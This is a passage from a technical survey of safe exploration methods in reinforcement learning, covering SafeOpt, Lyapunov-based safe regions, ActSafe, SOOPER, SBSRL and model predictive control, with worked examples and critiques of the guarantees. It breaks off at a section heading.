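In his thesis *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Berkenkamp (2019) distinguishes safe exploration from the problem of a badly specified goal. An agent with the wrong goal would misbehave even if it had a perfect model. In safe exploration, the designer can say what counts as unsafe, but the agent does not know which actions lead to unsafe outcomes.

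An agent cannot explore without risk unless it has prior knowledge. Suppose two trolleys have responded identically to every push so far, but the next, untried push would move one a centimetre and burn out the other's motor. The agent cannot tell from its data which trolley it has, so if it refuses all risk, it can never try that push on either. The same argument applies to the first push. The agent therefore needs a safe place to start and a reason to believe that similar actions have similar effects. The second assumption is usually a limit on the slope or the RKHS norm of the unknown function.

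### Being able to get back

A novice pilot of a model helicopter lifts it only slightly off the ground, so that switching off the engine is still a safe way to land. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) turns this habit into a definition of safety. A decision process is *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy, so it can eventually undo every mistake. Most exploration algorithms with performance guarantees assume ergodicity, but this assumption fails for a helicopter because it cannot take off again after a crash.

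Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require the agent to preserve its way home. It leaves a home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy, and someone recalls it at a random time $T$. The exploration policy is safe at level $q$ if there is a return policy $\rho$ such that

$$\mathbb E_{f \sim b}\big[\,P_f(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ by following } \rho \text{ from } s_T)\,\big] \ge q$$

where $b$ is the agent's belief about the dynamics $f$. The same $\rho$ has to serve for all the dynamics the agent considers possible. If one of two doors leads home and the other into a pit, a way back certainly exists, but an agent that cannot tell the doors apart has only a 50% chance of finding it.

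Deciding whether a safe policy exists is *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Planning with the average of the possible dynamics would be much easier, but it overestimates safety. In one of the paper's examples, a robot may step into a square from which the way back is permanently blocked in one case out of five, so its true chance of returning is 0.8. Under the average dynamics, each attempt to return succeeds with probability 0.8, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to return eventually.

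Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average dynamics but deduct a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb E_{f\sim b}\big[\min\big(0,\; P_f(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

where $\bar P$ is the average transition probability. In the example this comes to −0.32 per attempt. The robot makes 1.25 attempts on average, which lowers the estimated chance of return from 1 to 0.6. The estimate doubles the true risk, but it never understates it. The agent can now find the best return policy by solving an ordinary decision process, and then the best exploration policy by solving a CMDP.

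They tested this on a simulated rover, using elevation data for two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater. With a required return probability of 0.98, the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, by more than twice as much as the ordinary explorer. With 0.70, it reduced it by 11 times as much. Safety did not conflict with learning here, because a rover stuck in a crater cannot explore the rest of the terrain. A constraint based on the average dynamics did as badly as no constraint, even at 0.98. The results come from a single map. Planning one step at 0.98 took about 6 seconds, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary explorer.

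### Growing a safe set of states

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent knows where each action leads and has to learn only which states are dangerous. Each state has an unknown safety value $r(s)$, which must stay at or above a threshold $h$. The agent can take noisy measurements of this value in the states it visits, and a Gaussian process (GP) gives a lower bound $l_t$ and an upper bound $u_t$ on the value for every state.

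The agent starts with a small set of safe states. It adds a new state $s$ when all of the following hold:

1. The state is predicted to be safe, because some state $s'$ already in the set satisfies $l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$, where $L$ limits how fast safety can change with the distance $d$.
2. The agent can reach it in one step from the set.
3. The agent can get back to the set by passing only through states that meet the first condition.

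In the trolley example, only the third condition excludes from the set the state of 0.6 metres and 1 metre per second. The trolley is still short of the mark in that state, and it can get there from the zero mark by accelerating hard.

The agent next measures a state in its safe set that could make the set larger if the state's true value equalled the upper bound. Among such states, it chooses the one with the widest error band and takes the shortest safe path there. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has also found every state that any learner with measurement accuracy $\epsilon$ could certify as safe from the same start.

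In a simulation of a 120-by-70-metre area in the same part of Mars, the algorithm explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. Without the third condition, the rover quickly reached a state from which it had no safe move. When the algorithm ignored steepness and required only a way back, the rover drove over the rim of the crater. A version that measured the most uncertain safe state stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

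The theorem does not cover this run because Turchetta and colleagues replaced the proven error band with a fixed one, meant to ensure safety at each step rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the GP to get both safety and good coverage, which would be difficult on a planet where a single mistake ends the mission.

### SafeOpt: growing a safe set of policies

The same idea works on the parameters of a policy. Each trial tests one parameter setting from start to finish, and the agent needs no model of the dynamics. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm that Fiedler and colleagues tested, for such problems. SafeOpt uses a GP to model performance and counts performance below a threshold $h$ as unsafe. Its safe set contains parameter settings and grows by the slope rule in the first condition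 above.

Within the safe set $S_t$, SafeOpt looks for two kinds of setting. A *possible improver* might be the best setting:

$$u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} l_t(x')$$

A *possible expander* might prove that some setting outside the set is safe:

$$u_t(x) - L\,\|x-x'\| \ge h \quad\text{for some } x' \notin S_t$$

SafeOpt tests whichever of these settings has the widest error band. Suppose the agent tunes the trolley's braking parameter $k_2$, with a threshold of 50 and a slope limit of 20. It has tested $k_2 = 2$ and knows that performance there is between 58 and 64. Every value from 1.6 to 2.4 is therefore safe.

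| $k_2$ | Predicted performance | Possible improver | Possible expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 50 to 68 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.0 | 58 to 64 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.4 | 50 to 57 | No | Yes |

Of these, SafeOpt tests 1.6, where the band is widest. If performance there is at least 60, every setting down to 1.1 also becomes safe.

The expanders matter because reaching a better setting may require testing mediocre ones first. On 100 random functions with 100 starting points each, a rival method that always tested the most promising safe setting sometimes got stuck, because its rule passed over poor settings at the edge of the safe set. Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded data from spinal stimulation in injured rats, where a bad electrode configuration can be painful. SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set and only rarely chose an unsafe configuration, while an optimiser without a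 safety rule quickly chose one.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) reported the first test on a real robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two parameters that determine how a small drone corrects its position and speed. The drone had 5 seconds to move 1 metre sideways. They set the safety threshold slightly below the performance of a poor but stable starting controller, because a threshold equal to that performance would have left no margin for trying anything new. They gave SafeOpt 10,000 combinations to choose from, including some certain to cause a crash. In 30 experiments it found a fast, smooth controller without testing an unsafe combination. An ordinary optimiser would have started where the GP was least certain, at a combination that makes the drone unstable.

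This was only one sequence of 30 experiments. The program also used a fixed error band of two standard deviations, the kind of guess that Fiedler and colleagues later criticised. The threshold measures safety only indirectly. An unstable controller performs badly if the test lasts long enough, but a controller can perform well while flying close to a wall. In his thesis, Berkenkamp extends SafeOpt to several safety limits separate from performance.

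SafeOpt suits policies with few parameters, because its grid of settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters, just as a grid of states does with the number of variables. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* proposes a way to choose tests without such a grid, but the agent still has to gather enough data. On the drone, the researchers expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a parameter to alter performance greatly, so each test reveals little about distant settings. Tuning PILCO's policy with 1,816 parameters this way would be infeasible. SafeOpt also reduces each test to a single number, although a drone test lasts 350 time steps and the data from every step could train a dynamics model.

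### Safe regions the agent may never find

Suppose values of $k_2$ between 2.5 and 3.5 are unsafe, while 3.6 is the best value. An agent that starts at 2 will never find it. The slope rule could certify 3.6 from 2.4 only if performance at 2.4 were so high that it could not fall below the threshold anywhere within a distance of 1.2. That would also certify the unsafe values in between, which cannot happen if the slope limit and the error band are correct. More data do not help, so Sui and colleagues promise only a result close to the best setting reachable from the start.

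With two or more parameters, there may be a safe way around the unsafe region. Otherwise the engineer can supply a second starting point on the far side, if one is known. Another option is to use a *trusted policy*, which Amodei and colleagues illustrate with a drone that may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy can still pull it out. An agent that monitors the drone during flight could try an untested setting and hand control to the trusted policy in time. SafeOpt cannot do this because it evaluates a test only after the test ends. Berkenkamp objects that methods with a known backup strategy in every state often assume the problem is already solved, since someone has to find that strategy first.

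### A region of attraction that grows with the data

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, return to dynamics models and need a backup policy only in a small region. The engineer supplies a rough model of the machine, a policy that stabilises it near the target, and a Lyapunov function $V$, which works like an energy that falls as the system approaches the target. A GP learns the error of the rough model. The safe set now contains states, and the agent enlarges it as follows:

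1. For each state $s$ and action $a$, use the GP to calculate an upper bound $u_n(s,a)$ on the value of $V$ after the next step.
2. Adjust the policy, and find the largest level $c$ such that the policy certainly lowers $V$ in every state with $V(s) \le c$. These states are the estimated region of attraction.
3. List the combinations of state and action for which $V(s) \le c$ and $u_n(s,a) \le c$.
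4. Choose the combination for which the next value of $V$ is most uncertain. Drive there under the current policy, take the action, add the result to the data, and return to step 1.

The policy has to lower $V$, but an exploratory action may raise it as long as the system stays inside the region, because the policy can bring the system back from there. For example, the trolley's level set is $V \le 0.02$. If the trolley is in a state with $V = 0.010$ and the model predicts $V = 0.014 \pm 0.004$ after a push, the agent may try the push even though it moves the trolley away from the target, because the upper bound of 0.018 is within the level set. With an error of $\pm 0.008$, the upper bound would be 0.022, and the agent would have to learn more from gentler pushes first.

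A computer cannot check every state in step 2, so it checks a grid that has a point within distance $\tau$ of every state. To cover the gaps, $V$ has to fall by an extra margin at each grid point:

$$u_n(s,\pi(s)) < V(s) - L_\Delta\,\tau, \qquad L_\Delta = L_V L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_V$$

where $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast $V$, the dynamics and the policy can change.

The main theorem assumes a correct bound on the RKHS norm of the rough model's error. Under this assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated region always lies inside the true region of attraction, and no exploratory action takes the system out of it. After a finite number of measurements, the agent has also explored everything that an ideal learner could certify with the same Lyapunov function and an accuracy of $\epsilon$. The bound on the number of measurements grows with the number of state-action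 combinations on the grid and with $1/\epsilon^2$, so it does not guarantee that exploration finishes soon.

### The inverted pendulum

The experiment uses a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright. Its motor is too weak to bring it back up once it tilts past a certain angle. The rough model has too little mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushes too weakly and is safe only in a small region. The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region had grown and still lay inside the true one, the policy performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen.

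In an earlier experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues, with a similar pendulum but a fixed policy, the safe region calculated from the rough model alone included states from which the real pendulum would fall. Learning protects against this error. After 100 measurements, the learned region was smaller than the true one.

Step 2 of the theorem's algorithm is intractable, so the program for the 2017 experiment first improves the policy by gradient descent, with a penalty where $V$ might not fall, and then computes the region for that policy. If the region shrinks, the agent can go back to the previous policy. This approach loses the guarantee of complete exploration. The program also fixes the error band at two standard deviations, so the safety guarantee holds only for each state separately, not for the whole region at once.

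### What the method costs

Checking the grid takes a lot of computation even for the trolley. With $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 2$, $V$ falls by as little as 0.0019 per step at the edge of the level set $V \le 0.02$. $L_\Delta$ is about 1.2 there, so $\tau$ has to be below 0.0016, which takes about 50,000 grid points even if the agent knows the dynamics perfectly. Closer to the target, $V$ falls by less, and eventually no grid is fine enough, so the method has to rely on the initial safe region there. With more state variables, the grid soon becomes unmanageable. But the agent does not have to do this calculation in real time, since it can keep running the last certified policy while it computes the next.

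Step 4 also assumes that the agent can choose freely where to take its next measurement. To take one at 0.7 metres with a speed of 0.1 metres per second, the trolley must first reach that state by a safe route, and on other machines there may be no such route. The 2017 paper acknowledges that unreachable states limit any safe exploration in practice. The paper also assumes deterministic dynamics, with noise only in the measurements, so the theorem does not cover a gust of wind that pushes the system out of the region.

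*Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (Devonport, Yin and Arcak, 2020) avoids the grid by using a kernel that makes the GP's mean and variance polynomials. A solver can then prove an inequality for all states at once by writing a polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, $x^2 - 2x + 2$ equals $(x-1)^2 + 1$, so it is positive for every $x$. The solver also searches for a new Lyapunov function and a new policy as data arrive, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues' theorem takes the Lyapunov function as given. A separate exploration policy steers the system towards uncertain states while keeping it inside the region, rather than choosing isolated points. However, a polynomial has to approximate the unknown part of the dynamics well, and the search for the largest region is non-convex, so the solver may not find it.

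Moldovan and Abbeel's exploration method optimises for reward as well as information, and SafeOpt searches for better settings as well as a larger safe set. The algorithms that enlarge a region of attraction, however, choose measurements only to reduce uncertainty. If a trolley's target is at 0.8 metres, they could still use many trials to measure precisely how it behaves at −3 metres, because those states are safe and the model's predictions there are uncertain.

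## Planning against every model the data allow: ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL

To grow a region of attraction, an agent needs a Lyapunov function and must take measurements at particular states. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses whole episodes and a cost budget instead, which suits tasks where the machine has to get somewhere rather than hold still. SOOPER and SBSRL, both from 2026, continue this work. All three algorithms come largely from one research group at ETH Zurich.

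The common principle is that a policy may run only if its expected cost stays within the budget $d$ under every plausible model $f$ in the set $\mathcal F_n$:

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal F_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

Suppose the trolley may spend 3 steps per episode past the mark. One policy costs between 0 and 2 steps, depending on which plausible model is true, so it may run. Another costs 1 step under the model's best guess but 5 under the worst plausible model, so it has to wait. If new data cut that 5 to 2.5, the second policy may run too. The agent therefore looks for data where the plausible models disagree. It measures how informative a policy is by adding up the model's standard deviations along a predicted episode:

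$$J_\sigma(\pi) = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big]$$

### Why nobody computes the worst case directly

If the trolley's mass were the only unknown, the agent could check a policy against the lightest and heaviest possible trolleys. But a Gaussian process (GP) allows a different error at every position, speed and force, so there are infinitely many plausible models. On a grid of states, a program could work backwards from the end of the episode and choose the worst permitted next state at each point, much as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does. But the grid quickly becomes too large as state variables are added, and the program would have to repeat the calculation for every policy the search considers.

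The proofs get around this with a bound on how much an error in the dynamics can change the cost. In the version in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the SBSRL paper, any two dynamics functions $f$ and $f'$ satisfy

$$|J_c(\pi,f) - J_c(\pi,f')| \le T\,C_{\max}\; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t} \frac{\|f(s_t,a_t) - f'(s_t,a_t)\|}{\sigma_w}\Big]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost of a step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the system's own noise, which has to be Gaussian. The noise helps because it blurs the difference. If two models disagree by much less than the noise, their next states mostly overlap, and so do the costs that follow.

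The bound is very loose. Suppose the trolley has noise of 0.05 in both position and velocity, and each episode has 100 steps costing at most 1 each. If two models differ by 0.001 at every step, the bound allows their costs to differ by 200, although no episode can cost more than 100. The bound also loosens as the noise shrinks, so the most precise machines get the weakest guarantees. The theorems also hold without Gaussian noise, but the data they require then grows exponentially with episode length.

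### ActSafe: explore first, then pursue the reward

ActSafe keeps a set $\mathcal S_n$ of policies that it has certified as safe, and proceeds in two phases:

1. Start from a set $\mathcal S_0$ of policies known to be within budget.
2. Run the policy in the current set with the highest $J_\sigma$, judged under the plausible model that makes it look most informative. Ignore the reward.
3. Refit the model, enlarge the safe set, and return to step 2.
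4. After $n^*$ episodes, stop exploring and choose the safe policy with the best return.

In step 3 a new policy $\pi$ joins the set if it is close to a policy $\pi'$ that is already there and has cost to spare:

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal F_n} J_c(\pi',f) + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$$

The distance $D$ bounds how much the cost can rise when the agent switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$. It grows with the difference between the two policies' actions, and follows from an argument like the one for two models. Using $D$ to expand the safe set extends SafeOpt's method to policies of any form.

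The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a correct bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, and known limits on how fast the dynamics and the cost can change. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that ActSafe runs then has an expected cost of at most $d$. The final policy's return is also within $\epsilon$ of the best that $H$ rounds of expansion could reach, provided that the exploration phase satisfies

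$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4} \ge K\,\frac{(H+1)\,T^6}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $K$ collects the remaining constants, $\gamma$ is the maximum information gain and $\beta$ the width factor of the error bands. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the factor $T^6/\epsilon^2$ alone is a trillion. The theorem shows that exploration ends, but nobody could use it to decide when to stop. In their GP experiments, As and colleagues stopped after ten episodes.

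They also call this idealised algorithm difficult to implement, so their programs drop the list of safe policies and search all policies directly under the worst-case constraint. This also lets the search select a policy on the far side of a band of unsafe settings, which SafeOpt cannot cross, if every plausible dynamics model predicts that the policy is safe.

### SOOPER: testing one action at a time

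ActSafe's exploration phase can earn arbitrarily little reward, because it chooses policies without regard to the task. Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER (*Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL*) to explore while performing the task. SOOPER needs a backup policy $\hat\pi$ that stays within budget under every model plausible at the start. The backup could be a cautious policy learned in a simulator or from old data.

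SOOPER never certifies the new policy as a whole. Before each action it asks what the episode would cost if the agent took this one action and then handed over to the backup. To avoid searching for the worst model, it uses the mean model and charges extra for uncertainty:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big]$$

With a large enough $\lambda$, this estimate is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model. The agent may take the action $a_t$ if

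$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The first term is the cost the episode has already incurred. If the test fails, the backup takes over for the rest of the episode. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the trolley has a budget of 3 and has already spent 1 step past the mark. For a gentle push, the model predicts a further cost of 0.8 and the uncertainty adds 0.7. The total is 2.5, which is within the budget, so the push goes ahead. For a harder push, the model predicts 1.2 and the uncertainty adds 1.1. The total of 3.3 exceeds the budget, so the backup takes control.

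The value of $\lambda$ in the proof comes from the same loose bound:

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n_s})\,\beta}{\sigma_w}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of state variables and $\bar C$ is a constant at least as large as the highest cost of a step. For the trolley with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = 3$ and $\bar C = 1$, it is about 14,000. A standard deviation of just 0.001 at one step would then add 14 to the estimated cost, so the backup would do nearly all the driving until the model was extremely accurate.

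SOOPER trains its policy in imagined episodes that end wherever the real agent would hand over to the backup. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the backup would still earn. If the agent has collected 20 and the estimate is 30, the episode is worth 50. A smoother approach that never triggers the backup might be worth 65, so the agent learns to prefer it. This makes the problem unconstrained, so there is no Lagrange multiplier or crash penalty to tune. The agent also gets an exploration bonus proportional to $\|\sigma_n\|$ at every step.

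With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is within budget in every episode, and the total shortfall in return compared with the best safe policy $\pi^*$ over $N$ episodes satisfies

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi_n)\big) \le \mathcal O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N\big)$$

Here $\bar\pi_n$ is the policy together with its backup, and $\Gamma$ is again an information gain, which grows slowly for smooth kernels. If we ignore the growth of $\Gamma$, running four times as many episodes halves the average shortfall per episode. This kind of guarantee is better for a machine that has to be useful while it learns, because ActSafe's theorem does not cover return before exploration ends.

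SOOPER's optimality guarantee depends on an extra assumption, that from every state the backup policy incurs no more safety cost than the best safe policy would. A cautious backup may satisfy this near the start and fail elsewhere. If the trolley's backup brakes at half force, it is harmless at low speed, but at 0.5 metres and 0.9 metres per second it lets the trolley run past the mark, whereas full braking would stop it in time. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that when the assumption fails, SOOPER finds only the best policy from which its backup can still take over within the safety budget.

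### SBSRL: a finite sample of models

SBSRL, short for sampling-based safe reinforcement learning, replaces the infinite set of plausible models with $M$ random functions from the GP. The agent draws them once, before learning. After every episode it clips each function to the current error bands, so a function that predicts a speed change of 0.12 where the band runs from 0.05 to 0.10 now predicts 0.10. The next policy solves

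$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi,\mu_n) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f_n^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \;\text{ for } m = 1,\dots,M, \qquad J_\sigma(\pi) \ge \kappa_n$$

where $\mu_n$ is the mean model. The policy has to keep within a tightened budget under all the sampled models.

The proof reuses the sampling argument behind the tubes of Prajapat and colleagues: with enough random functions, at least one is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. A policy that satisfies the limit under all of them satisfies it under that one too. The real cost can exceed that model's by at most

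$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\sqrt{n_s}\;\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

which is exactly the amount by which SBSRL tightens the budget. Clipping cannot spoil the argument, because the truth lies inside the bands and clipping can only move a sample closer to it. As with the tubes, the true dynamics need only have a bounded norm.

The number of samples has to satisfy

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-n_s(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

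where $B$ is the norm bound and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required closeness $\zeta$ gets smaller. For the trolley with $B = 3$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is at least 37,000 models even if $\phi$ were zero. It would be far from zero, because tightening the budget by just one step requires $\zeta$ to be about 3.5 millionths. The experiments used 30 GP samples or 5 neural networks. The paper calls its formula a conservative worst case and reports that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but that is an observation about a few tasks, and the theorem does not cover it.

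SBSRL explores through the last constraint in its problem, which requires a policy's uncertainty to be at least $\kappa$. SOOPER instead uses a weighted bonus, and the wrong weight can cause too much or too little exploration. Suppose one safe policy has a return of 65 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has a return of 60 and an uncertainty of 2. With a bonus weight of 1 the agent picks the first, and with a weight of 5 the second. With an exploration constraint of $\kappa = 0.4$, the first policy is uncertain enough, so the agent runs it and loses no return. The agent would accept the lower return only if $\kappa$ were above 0.5.

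When no safe policy reaches the threshold any more, little is left to learn within the safe set, so the agent drops the exploration constraint and maximises return. With the theorem's threshold, this switch happens after a finite number of episodes, roughly proportional to $\gamma^3/\epsilon^2$, where $\gamma$ is the information gain. The final policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy connected to the starting ones by an unbroken path of safe policies, each of which satisfies the safety constraint with some margin.

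The theoretical threshold is hard to calculate, so SBSRL uses a tuned, fixed value. When the threshold was too high, no policy could meet it, the program switched the constraint off early, and the agent behaved greedily. When it was very low, learning slowed down. SBSRL was not very sensitive to the threshold, but the value still has to be chosen.

| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
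| Substitute for the worst model | Worst of several random predictions, or an uncertainty charge | Uncertainty charge on cost | A limit under each sampled model |
| Exploration | Separate phase without reward | Bonus added to reward | Minimum uncertainty per episode |
| Required at the start | Policies that are safe on the real system | A backup that is safe under every initial model | A policy that is safe under every initial model, with a margin |
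| Guarantee on return | Near-optimal after exploration | Limited total shortfall while learning | Near-optimal once exploration stops |

### Pendulum and cart-pole with Gaussian processes

As and colleagues tested ActSafe with GPs on two simulated systems, a pendulum that must not swing too fast and a pole on a cart that should stay near the centre of its track. The agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan a swing-up, a task it had not practised. It stayed within the limits while exploring. A version that planned with the mean model alone broke them, as did OPAX, which explores for information without constraints. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

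SBSRL repeated the comparison on the same two systems, with five training runs each. It stayed within the limits in every episode and came close to the best possible return. Planning with the mean model again led to violations on both systems. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes before pursuing the reward.

These results support the principle, since the safe agents differ from the unsafe ones only in how they use the model's uncertainty. They are weaker evidence for the theorems, because both papers' main experiments simulate each trajectory by drawing a fresh error at every step, which understates errors that persist. The SBSRL paper says that its theory does not cover this shortcut. It also reports tests with complete random functions, as the theory requires, and those caused no violations either. A variant that drew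 new functions after every episode slightly exceeded the limit on the cart-pole. The shortcut seems to have done no harm on these tasks, but they are small and have smooth dynamics.

ActSafe's theorem cannot apply to its pendulum experiment, which had a budget of exactly zero. Under Gaussian noise, no starting policy can have an expected cost of exactly zero, and if the simulator had no noise, the theorem's noise assumption would fail. In both papers, the planner enforced the limits through a large fixed penalty, which does not rule out violations.

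### ActSafe with camera images

For tasks with images, ActSafe replaces the GP with an ensemble of recurrent latent models. Like SOOPER, it adds the ensemble's disagreement to the cost. The weight on this disagreement is a hyperparameter, and a log barrier keeps the policy within budget.

A network with random initial weights cannot predict which actions are dangerous, so As and colleagues gave every algorithm a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which violations did not count. The warm-up is only 4% of the 5 million training steps, but it lasts 200 full episodes. They compare it to collecting data under supervision in a controlled setting. This is reasonable for a small robot in a padded room, but the violation count then excludes the period when the agent has learned least.

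After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded the budget of 25 on Safety Gym tasks much less than LAMBDA did, with slightly lower returns. Part of this safety gain came from the optimiser. When the researchers replaced the log barrier with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian, the agent exceeded its budget during learning despite the same warm-up.

Exploration mattered most when rewards were rare. On three tasks without hints about where the goal was, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued only the reward, and it exceeded the budget once. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, the unconstrained explorer OPAX needed 1.25 million steps to learn enough for a good policy, while ActSafe needed 1 million. The constraint apparently sped up learning by keeping the agent out of regions irrelevant to the task. Similarly, the simulated Mars rover learned more when it had to preserve its way home.

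A simulator can replace the warm-up. In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one version of a task before the researchers changed the motor and the friction. After the change, an agent without the uncertainty penalty and the log barrier sometimes exceeded the budget.

### What the backup policy contributes

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues gave SOOPER backup policies from altered versions of five tasks. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five, and its return matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within budget. They estimated cost by averaging over 128 episodes, which is appropriate for a guarantee about expected cost, but they left out the discounting that the theorem uses.

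A backup can also teach the agent something about the task. When the researchers halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, they compared a backup that could already drive to the larger goal with one that only braked. Both kept the robot safe, but it learned more slowly with the braking backup. Two versions that learned their new policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

Ending the imagined episodes at the handover was also important. In a version that let them continue, the agent kept incurring high costs on the cart-pole and a simulated race car, because nothing in its training discouraged it from triggering the backup.

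### The race car

SOOPER and SBSRL both learned on a real, fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second, and both the steering and the tracking cameras had delays.

SOOPER started with a backup policy from a physics simulator. Over five training runs it roughly doubled the backup's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. SBSRL had no simulator. It started with 25,000 transitions (about seven minutes of driving) collected with a safe but mediocre policy, and then trained online for 75 episodes. Its model took the last five measurements and actions as input to cope with the delays. This input has 45 numbers, which would be difficult for a GP. In three runs SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that averaged its five cost estimates, instead of enforcing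 the limit under each network, had higher costs.

This is better evidence than most safe exploration methods have, because the car was learning on the floor and could have crashed. But there were few runs. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure in up to 45% of training runs, and three are weaker evidence. Both papers plot averages over their runs, which could hide a bad run.

"Safe" here means that the expected total cost stays within a budget. In the SBSRL experiment, the cost is the kinetic energy that the car loses in collisions, and the budget of 15 deliberately allows light contact with the tyres. The theorems for all three algorithms limit only the expected total, so a rare heavy collision can still fit the budget. SOOPER's running total gives some protection within an episode, because a heavy loss makes the backup take over, but only after the collision. Both 2026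 papers leave limits on individual states to future work.

The proofs do not cover the car experiments because they require a calibrated model, and neither paper shows that its ensemble is calibrated. The SBSRL paper calls its neural version a heuristic that lacks the theorems' guarantees. Wendl and colleagues report that ensemble disagreement measured uncertainty reliably in practice. However, Singh's walking-robot ensemble was badly overconfident, and enforcing a limit under five networks gives little protection against an error they share.

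SBSRL has been run more often in simulation, where it stayed within budget in 25 runs per task and earned more reward than SOOPER. Those runs started from five initial models, all learned from the same data set, so they are weaker evidence than 25 independent runs.

### What the designer has to know already

All three algorithms need a safe place to start and a valid bound on the model's error, and these requirements are connected. In SBSRL, for example, some policy has to be safe under every function in the initial error band, which is $B$ times the GP's standard deviation before any data arrive.

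For the trolley, full braking changes the velocity by 0.1 metres per second at each step. If the initial standard deviation is 0.01 and $B = 3$, the model may be wrong by up to 0.03, so the brakes have at least 70% of their nominal strength and a slow policy is provably safe. With a standard deviation of 0.04, the error could be as large as 0.12. The plausible models would then include a trolley that speeds up by 0.02 metres per second at every step even under full braking, and passes the mark after about 32 steps. No policy is safe for that trolley, so SBSRL could not start.

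Choosing a smaller $B$ can let learning begin, but if the bound is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, as with SafeOpt. On the race car, the researchers could begin learning because they already had a policy that drove safely, or a simulator good enough to produce one. They also relied on resetting the car before each episode. A robot on its own would have to learn, safely, how to return to the start, and both 2026 papers list learning without resets as an open problem.

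## Correcting actions during operation: predictive control, filters and shields

SOOPER's switch to a backup policy limits only the expected cost of an episode. Control engineers have stricter methods that keep every state within its limits. The controller can plan actions that respect these limits, or a separate component can check the policy's actions before they reach the motor.

### Planning a short way ahead

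In *model predictive control* (MPC), the controller finds the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first one, measures the new state and plans again. For a horizon of $N$ steps it solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \sum_{i} \text{loss}(x_i,a_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,a_i),\;\; x_i \in X,\;\; a_i \in U,\;\; x_N \in S$$

For the trolley, the loss could be the squared distance from 0.8 metres. $X$ contains the states up to the mark, and $U$ the forces up to 1 newton. If a jolt pushes the trolley off its path, the next plan starts from the new state.

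The condition on $x_N$ keeps the trolley safe. Without it, a crash could already be unavoidable but fall after the end of the plan, where the controller doesn't check, as can happen with a short rollout. Suppose the *terminal set* $S$ contains only states in which the trolley stands still at or before the mark. Every plan then ends with the trolley parked, and it can stay parked by applying no force. A tenth of a second later, the controller can form another valid plan by taking the rest of the old one and adding one more step of standing still. If it starts with a valid plan, it therefore always has one.

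This argument requires a backup policy that never leaves $S$, and a model that is exactly right.

### Keeping a way back under a learned model

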